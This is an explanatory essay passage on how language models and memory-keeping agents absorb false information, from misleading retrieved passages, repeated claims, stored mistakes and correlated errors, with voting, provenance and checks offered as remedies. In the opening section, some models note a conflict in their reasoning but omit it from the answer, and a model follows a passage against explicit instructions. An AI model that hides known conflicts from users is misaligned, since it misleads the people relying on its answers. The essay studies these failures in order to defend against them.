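*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 86 questions about psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a generator model wrote an article supporting a plausible wrong answer. Taken together, the five models chose the article's answer in most cases, though the GPT and Claude models did so less often than the others. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer.

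Luo and colleagues also embedded the false claims in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which a reader is also least likely to catch. The models themselves rated the claims' plausibility, so experts might have ranked them differently.

Instructions provide only partial protection. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge:

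| Passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | 89.2% |
| Contradicts it implausibly | 71.8% |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 33.7% |

"Accuracy" here means giving the answer the model had consistently given before. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so some switches may not have been factual mistakes, but they all went against the instruction. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the opposite instruction, to use only the passage, an implausible contradiction lowered its score by about 31 points.

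A false passage seems to override the model's knowledge without erasing it. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), one model answered 92.8% of questions correctly without retrieval and 36.0% with misleading passages. Telling models to be sceptical wasn't enough to prevent such losses. One method recovered many of the correct answers by adjusting, as the model wrote, how strongly the passage and the model's own knowledge influenced the answer.

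Some of the damage can come from retrieval itself. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o three passages for each of 74 questions that it had answered correctly without any:

| False passages out of three | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28 (38%) |
| 1 | 31 (42%) |
| 2 | 34 (46%) |
| 3 | 42 (57%) |

The first row is a control. GPT-4o lost 28 answers even with ordinary Wikipedia passages, perhaps because some were incomplete or irrelevant. The sample is small and the model is old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

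### The same claim several times

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that models prefer some kinds of source to others, but that repeating a claim from less credible sources can reverse this preference. Retrieval is therefore vulnerable to common-cause errors, since ten web pages may all have copied the same mistake. Their remedy reduced the bias towards repeated claims by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

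Adding documents that don't repeat the error can make a model less likely to adopt it. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o four more related documents alongside the altered one, it adopted the false answer 38% of the time instead of 58%.

Repetition also matters when several agents share a conversation. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) examined 220 cases in which agents scheduling a meeting had accepted a false claim about whether someone was travelling. When the agents were asked again with the whole conversation in view, they gave the false answer 58% of the time. After the researchers removed the messages supporting the false claim, false answers fell to 2% and correct answers rose from 18% to 80%.

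### When an agent copies its own mistakes

Agents tend to copy what they did before. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake and store it again.

They compared four policies, mostly using the small model GPT-4o mini. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one classified attacks on a network:

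| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its initial records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Whatever a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only results that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, while storing only correct results was best for all three agents. To see how much the errors in memory mattered, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. For the agent that stored everything, the improvement grew as it completed more tasks.

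A delivery agent that usually copies the most similar plan in its memory can turn one bad record into several. Suppose the bridge is closed and the ring road is the right way across the river. On its first task, the agent has no plan to copy and doesn't check whether the bridge is open.

| Task | If the agent stores every plan | If it stores only plans that a driver confirms |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mill Lane, across the river | Plans to use the bridge and stores plan A | Makes the same mistake, but the driver reports it and the agent stores nothing |
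| 2. Mill Square, across the river | Copies A and stores plan B | Looks up the bridge, takes the ring road and stores that plan |
| 3. The school, across the river | Finds that A and B agree, uses the bridge and stores a rule: "Cross the river by the bridge" | Copies the ring-road plan |
| 4. The hospital, across the river | Follows the rule | Copies the ring-road plan |
| 5. The station, on the near side | Plans correctly | Plans correctly |

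All four trips across the river fail without the check, but only the first fails with it. The trip to the station succeeds either way because it doesn't depend on the bridge. If someone deletes plan A after the fourth task, plan B and the rule still send vans to the bridge. Finding them requires a record of what each was derived from, like the justifications in Doyle's truth maintenance system.

The check has to use information from outside the memory. A reviewer that compared plan B only with earlier plans would approve it, because it matches plan A.

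A rough calculation shows how checking can turn a harmful memory into a useful one. Suppose an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong when it works them out afresh. It copies a stored record on 90% of tasks, always reproducing any mistake and spoiling a good record 2% of the time. If a fraction y of its records are wrong, the fraction of tasks it gets wrong is

$$x=0.9\,\big[y+0.02\,(1-y)\big]+0.1\times0.10$$

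If the agent stores every result, the share of records that are wrong eventually equals the share of tasks it gets wrong, and both settle at about 24%. If a check catches 80% of the wrong results before storage, about 0.7% of the records are wrong and the agent gets 3.4% of tasks wrong. Compared with having no memory, this memory more than doubles the agent's error rate without the check but cuts it by about two thirds with the check.

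### Lessons that outlive their evidence

A short lesson is easier to reuse than a full record, but it omits details that might show where it applies. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that wrote guidance for each task and then discarded it with agents that stored it for later. Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four comparisons. Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of simulated household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 96.0% and 92.7%, respectively.

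Wang and colleagues suggest that a faulty lesson influences what the agent does, and that the agent later draws the same faulty lesson from the record of its actions. Deleting the original lesson doesn't fully break this cycle, because the agent still keeps those records. Their evidence for the cycle is an association between earlier and later lessons, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

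Wrong items cause only some of the failures linked to memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A language model judged that following a stored item led to the failure in 52% of cases, but that the item itself was wrong in only 20%. In most of the other memory-related failures, the agent applied a correct item where it didn't fit, misused it or overlooked a better one. The remaining 48% of cases had no link to memory, so some may have been due to chance.

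A record can also become wrong when the world changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models whose earlier experience was out of date. When the models had done the earlier task themselves, they succeeded in 46% of runs, and they read back what they had just saved to check it in only 30%. When the researchers replaced that history with a handwritten one that included this check, the models copied the check in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%, so models can copy good habits from their history as well as mistakes.

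Agents aren't good at noticing such changes unaided. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites research in which the best models recognised an invalidated memory only about 55% of the time. Regularly rewriting the notes may not help, because false claims can survive each rewrite, as *KEEPER* (2026) describes.

One defence is to make the agent cite the episodes behind each lesson. In an example from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that concludes a service is unreliable would have to cite three actual failures. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* links each stored item to its source, so that the agent can check the evidence before following it. In one of its cases, an agent failed because it followed a rule that contradicted the run it came from.

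### Deleting records

Deletion works well only if there is a reliable way to tell good records from bad ones. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged results against known answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because an unreliable judge can delete useful records.

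Deleting records that the agent seldom retrieved was less risky. It cut the strictly checked hospital memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. But this mainly saves space, since an agent may retrieve a bad record often enough that it isn't deleted.

### Outside the model or in its weights?

Errors are easier to correct in an external store than in a model's weights. Someone can find a false record, see its date and source, and delete it without changing the weights. Removing a false passage from the prompt doesn't affect what the model learned in training, whereas Tian and Rizoiu's corrective training left models guessing in the card game.

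Slocum and colleagues found that false facts in the prompt are also easier to argue away. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that an ordinary model still held such a fact after two rebuttals in only 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47–55% for models trained to accept facts supplied in this way. But nobody rebuts most of the passages a model retrieves, so a false fact that the model would drop if challenged can still determine its answer.

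A model's own earlier answer is harder to change. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested models on borderline questions with their previous answer in context. When that answer was wrong, a note giving only the right answer corrected it 23.3% of the time, while a note that also gave reasons corrected it 71.4% of the time. When the previous answer was right, a false note changed it 1.9% of the time without reasons and 20.5% of the time with them. An agent that reads its own records before each task may therefore need an explanation of why a record is wrong, as well as a correction.

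## How should a machine be built to reason with partly wrong knowledge?

The simplest protection against a bad record is to keep several records of the same fact and compare them. The theory dates to John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He imagined a machine made of simple components, each with a small probability of giving the wrong output, and asked how reliable the whole machine could be. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" rather than as an accident.

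### Voting among unreliable parts

Suppose three independent sources each answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3$$

If p is 0.1, the majority is wrong with a probability of only 0.028.

In a real machine, the component that counts the votes can fail too. If it reverses the result with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

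$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3p^2-2p^3)$$

If the counter that takes a majority vote errs 1% of the time (ε = 0.01), a vote among three inputs that are each wrong 10% of the time gives an output that is wrong 3.7% of the time. A second vote among three such outputs reduces this to 1.4%, but further votes can't reduce it below the counter's own error rate of 1%. Von Neumann solved this by carrying each signal on a bundle of many wires and restoring agreement among the wires after each operation, so that no single component decides the result. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in a presentation of the lectures, summarise the result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero.

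The machine's components must be fairly good to begin with. Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it needed better neurons than he could expect in real brains. The machine also has to keep restoring what it stores, because information decays even while a computation is running (Gács, 1986).

The components must also fail independently. Suppose that in 5% of cases all the sources share one mistake, perhaps because they copied the same misprint, and that in the other 95% they make independent mistakes as before. With three sources, the majority is now wrong with a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 0.077. Adding sources removes only the independent mistakes:

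| Sources | Majority wrong, independent mistakes only | Majority wrong, with 5% shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that something they share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. Shared influences that leave every voter better than chance only slow the improvement. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n is worth, judged by how much its share of correct votes varies:

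$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

Here γ is the correlation between two voters. In the example with shared mistakes it is about 0.31, so by this measure even a thousand sources are equivalent to only about three independent ones.

### Different models, same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and one from 349. When two models in the smaller collection both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger collection, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company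 shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing the weaker models in a group with stronger ones may therefore improve each answer while making the group less independent.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, which was better than 11 of the models but worse than the best, which scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often missed a right answer that some model had given. Some of the hardest questions depended on a recent court ruling or on a document that the researchers hadn't supplied, so all the models lacked the same information.

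If every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Estimates based on the correlations between pairs of models gave only about 2%, so they can make a group look safer than it is. The 5.2% figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and the models needn't all have given the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports, though, that 37 older models all missed 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and that on one of these they all chose the same wrong option.

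### A million correct steps

Voting can still work extremely well when mistakes are scattered. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

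They gave each move to a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and has a single rival, the right one wins with probability

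$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Without voting, a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. With k = 3, the formula gives about one wrong decision in a billion, so the whole run should succeed about 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used this value, and their system solved the puzzle without an error.

A few moves were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. Discarding them did more to prevent two wrong votes on the same move than to lower the average error rate.

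The method works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step, and a shared false premise can prevent that. The prompts gave the strategy for an even number of disks. If they had given the one for an odd number, models that followed it faithfully would have agreed on more than a million legal moves and left the stack on the wrong peg. If a false premise reduces the chance of a right answer to 10%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces it further, to 0.14%. Similarly, a hundred route planners that all read the same false bridge record will agree on the wrong route.

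### Matching the remedy to the error

Different errors therefore need different remedies:

| Error | Example | Main remedy | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered noise | One of several readings has a wrong digit | Independent copies and a vote | The copies share a cause |
| Coherent falsehood | Every reference book repeats one misprint | Observation, or a source with a separate origin | Everything would look the same if the falsehood were true |
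| Contradiction | Two records disagree about a bridge | Rely only on what holds whichever is right, until evidence decides | Both records are wrong |
| Outdated fact | A bridge has closed since the last survey | Dates and regular rechecking | The fact changes between checks |
| False item already used in many conclusions | Forty plans rest on one wrong rule | A record of what rests on it, then withdrawal | A conclusion has lost the record of its source |

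Containment helps against all of these because it can limit the damage before anyone notices an error. Besides storing facts in small pieces, a designer can give each task only the facts it needs. Meyerson and colleagues' system also does this by starting each call afresh from the position of the disks, so a muddled argument about one move doesn't affect the next unless it changes the recorded position.

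Even a store that was once perfect accumulates outdated facts. If 2% of its facts change each month and nobody updates them, 22% will be wrong after a year and about half after three years. To keep the proportion below 5%, someone has to recheck each fact about every two and a half months. Facts change at different rates, so it makes sense to recheck a road closure far more often than the length of a bridge.

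Provenance records can show, before a vote, that ten web pages copied one leaflet and should count as a single source. After a correction, they identify which conclusions to withdraw, as in Doyle's truth maintenance system. The records work only for items that the system stores separately, not for what a model holds in its weights.

Checks also have to be independent of what they check. A second language model is a convenient reviewer, but it will approve any mistake it shares with the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' work, shared mistakes led it to overrate models less accurate than itself. A driver's report or a measurement is usually a better check, because it doesn't come from the same text as the knowledge being checked.

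A system's decisions need testing as well as its answers, since Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models could recall the right capitals and still fail at the card game. Random tests find such failures inefficiently. If an error affects one decision in 200, a hundred random tests will miss it 61% of the time, and it takes about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Engineers can also use provenance to list the decisions that depended on a corrected item and test those first.

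Good test results don't prove that a system is reliable enough to use. Cherniak's example is MYCIN, which diagnosed infections and had outperformed doctors for over a decade. Yet in 1985 an expert in the field knew of only a handful of diagnostic programs in regular clinical use, and MYCIN wasn't one of them. Cherniak argues that choosing test cases is very hard because the right choice depends on what people will want from the program.

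### Minsky's case for mixed machines

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued in 1991 that an intelligent machine should store knowledge in several different forms. Researchers were then divided between symbolic systems, which use explicit rules and facts, and neural networks, and Minsky thought both had serious weaknesses. A logical rule applies only when its conditions match exactly, so it works poorly for exceptions and near misses. A neural network handles near misses well, but its knowledge is stored as thousands of numbers that other parts of the machine can't read or reason about.

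A machine that can represent a problem in several ways can switch to another when one fails. For example, a delivery planner might have a map, a set of traffic rules and a collection of past trips. If the map shows no route to a new street, a past trip to a neighbouring house may still help.

Minsky saw conflicts between these forms of knowledge as useful. He suggested that when two pieces of knowledge disagree, the machine should ignore both and consult a third, independent part. If the map and the traffic rules disagree about a bridge, the planner could check whether any van has recently crossed it. The machine then doesn't have to decide which one is wrong, but this works only if the third part doesn't depend on the same mistake.

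Language models now handle the nested structure of sentences well, which Minsky didn't expect of a simple, uniform neural network. But their attention layers arguably provide some of the extra structure he thought necessary. His complaint that neural networks are opaque still applies.

One objection is that a machine with more parts has more ways to fail. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. If each pair has a 1% chance of interacting badly, the chance that a machine has no such fault is 64% with ten parts and 15% with 20. Minsky recognised this problem in rule-based programs, where each new rule is more likely than the last to interact unexpectedly with the others.

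Minsky proposed keeping most connections within small groups of specialised parts, with managing parts to coordinate them and other parts to monitor the managers. If 20 parts communicate only through one manager, there are 20 connections instead of 190, and the chance of no bad interactions rises to about 82%. But an error in the manager can then affect all 20 parts. Minsky supported this design with arguments rather than experiments.

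Mixing is most likely to help when the parts fail on different problems. Chen concludes something similar about groups of language models, which gained from including models that failed on different questions rather than from having more models. A map and a record of past trips are more likely to fail on different problems than two language models trained on much the same text. But if someone compiled the map from those trips, the map and the record can share errors despite their different forms.

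### How much should the parts share?

In a machine, as in a fragmented mind, isolation keeps an error away from other items but also from the evidence against it. A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a store has 100 items, one of them false, and that any of five others would reveal the mistake if the system considered the two together. A designer divides the items at random into compartments of equal size, and the system reasons only within each compartment:

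| Items per compartment | Other items the error can reach | Chance that the system finds the error | Average number of items permanently exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 100% | 0 |
| 50 | 49 | 97% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 19 | 66% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 9 | 39% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The last column is the number of items the error can reach multiplied by the chance that it survives. Lasting exposure is greatest with compartments of intermediate size, which are large enough for an error to spread but often too small to contain the evidence against it. With no compartments, the error can reach everything, but only until the system finds it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the system finds the error and how much harm it does in the meantime.

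If each compartment holds only one item, an error cannot spread, but the compartments are almost useless because items in different compartments cannot be combined. A planner, for example, needs both the ferry's departure time and the driving time to the harbour to decide when to send the van. Any measure that halves the reach of an error also halves the number of facts that a true item can be combined with.

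Real compartments group facts by subject rather than at random, which puts an error near the evidence most likely to expose it, but also near the conclusions most likely to depend on it.

A designer can reduce the trade-off by checking for conflicts across compartments while keeping inference within each one. For example, a separate program could compare records across all compartments each night and flag conflicts without drawing any conclusions from them. Evidence in one compartment could then reveal an error in another without the error spreading. This takes more computation, since 10,000 records form about 50 million pairs, and it catches only errors that conflict with something else in the store.

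A system can also tolerate errors so well that nobody repairs them. Suppose three sources vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is normally wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. One source then breaks and is wrong every time. The majority is now right only when both of the other sources are right, so it is wrong 19% of the time, almost twice as often as a single working source. A user who sees only the final answers may not notice the fault, because 81% of them are still right.

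The disagreements reveal the problem much sooner. The votes are split on 27% of questions when all three sources work, and on 99% when one is broken. The system should therefore record every split vote, even when the majority is right, and someone has to read the record. If all three sources made the same mistake, the vote would not split and the mistake would not appear in the record.

### One wrong dose

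Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft prescriptions from stored drug records. The highest safe daily dose of one drug is 5 mg, but a supplier's list gives it as 50 mg because of a typo.

The store accepts a dose only if independent sources agree on it. Two other databases also give 50 mg, but their provenance records show that both copied the supplier's list, so the program counts all three as one source. It then checks the manufacturer's label, which gives 5 mg. The program marks the dose as disputed and stops drafting prescriptions for this drug, but continues drafting them for all other drugs.

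Suppose instead that the two databases have lost the record of their shared source. The program treats them as independent and stores 50 mg as the limit. Over the next month, the model drafts 40 prescriptions using this limit and stores a new rule that patients with weak kidneys can take half the maximum, or 25 mg. Containment keeps the mistake from affecting other drugs but doesn't protect these patients, because their prescriptions depend on the wrong limit.

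A check against the pharmacy's stock could still catch the mistake. The drug comes only in 5 mg tablets, so a 50 mg dose means taking ten at once, which is unusual enough for a program to refer it to a pharmacist. The tablet size comes from the packet, so the typing mistake in the supplier's list can't have affected it.

Waiting for signs of harm would be a much worse check. Suppose the program gives its record a 0.999 probability of being correct, and an abnormal blood test is ten times as likely if the dose is too high. By Bayes's rule, three independent abnormal tests would lower that probability only to about one half.

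Once the pharmacist confirms that the limit is 5 mg, the program uses its provenance records to find the 40 prescriptions and the kidney rule. It withdraws the rule and works out a new one. Twelve of the prescriptions were for 5 mg or less, so they need only a check against the new kidney rule. The program cancels the other 28 and gives a doctor a list of people to contact, because it can't undo doses already taken.

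To confirm the repair, the hospital should ask the model for the maximum dose and also have it draft prescriptions for an ordinary adult, for someone with weak kidneys and for someone switching from a similar drug. It should test a few prescriptions for unrelated drugs too, in case the correction has introduced errors there. These tests matter most if someone has also fine-tuned the model on the supplier's list, because deleting the record wouldn't remove the false dose from its weights.

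The evidence for these safeguards is uneven:

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Voting among independent sources | Proved for independent faults and successful in the million-step puzzle, but weak against shared mistakes |
| Discounting copied claims | Schuster and colleagues reduced language models' bias towards repeated claims |
| Setting contradictions aside | Proved for databases with explicit rules |
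| Checking results before storing them | Improved all three agents that Xiong and colleagues tested when the check used known right answers |
| Withdrawing conclusions through provenance | Established in symbolic programs that record each inference, but much less tested in language-model agents |
| Checks that cross compartments without sharing conclusions | Only proposed |
| Testing decisions after a correction | Revealed failures that recall tests missed, but not yet shown to prevent harm in use |

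None of these experiments involved a hospital or tested all the safeguards together, and the safeguards could interfere with one another. If the program stops drafting prescriptions whenever two sources disagree, a harmless typing mistake in one database could delay a drug that a patient urgently needs. The hospital would need a pharmacist who can resolve such disagreements quickly, and a rule for what to do when no one is available.
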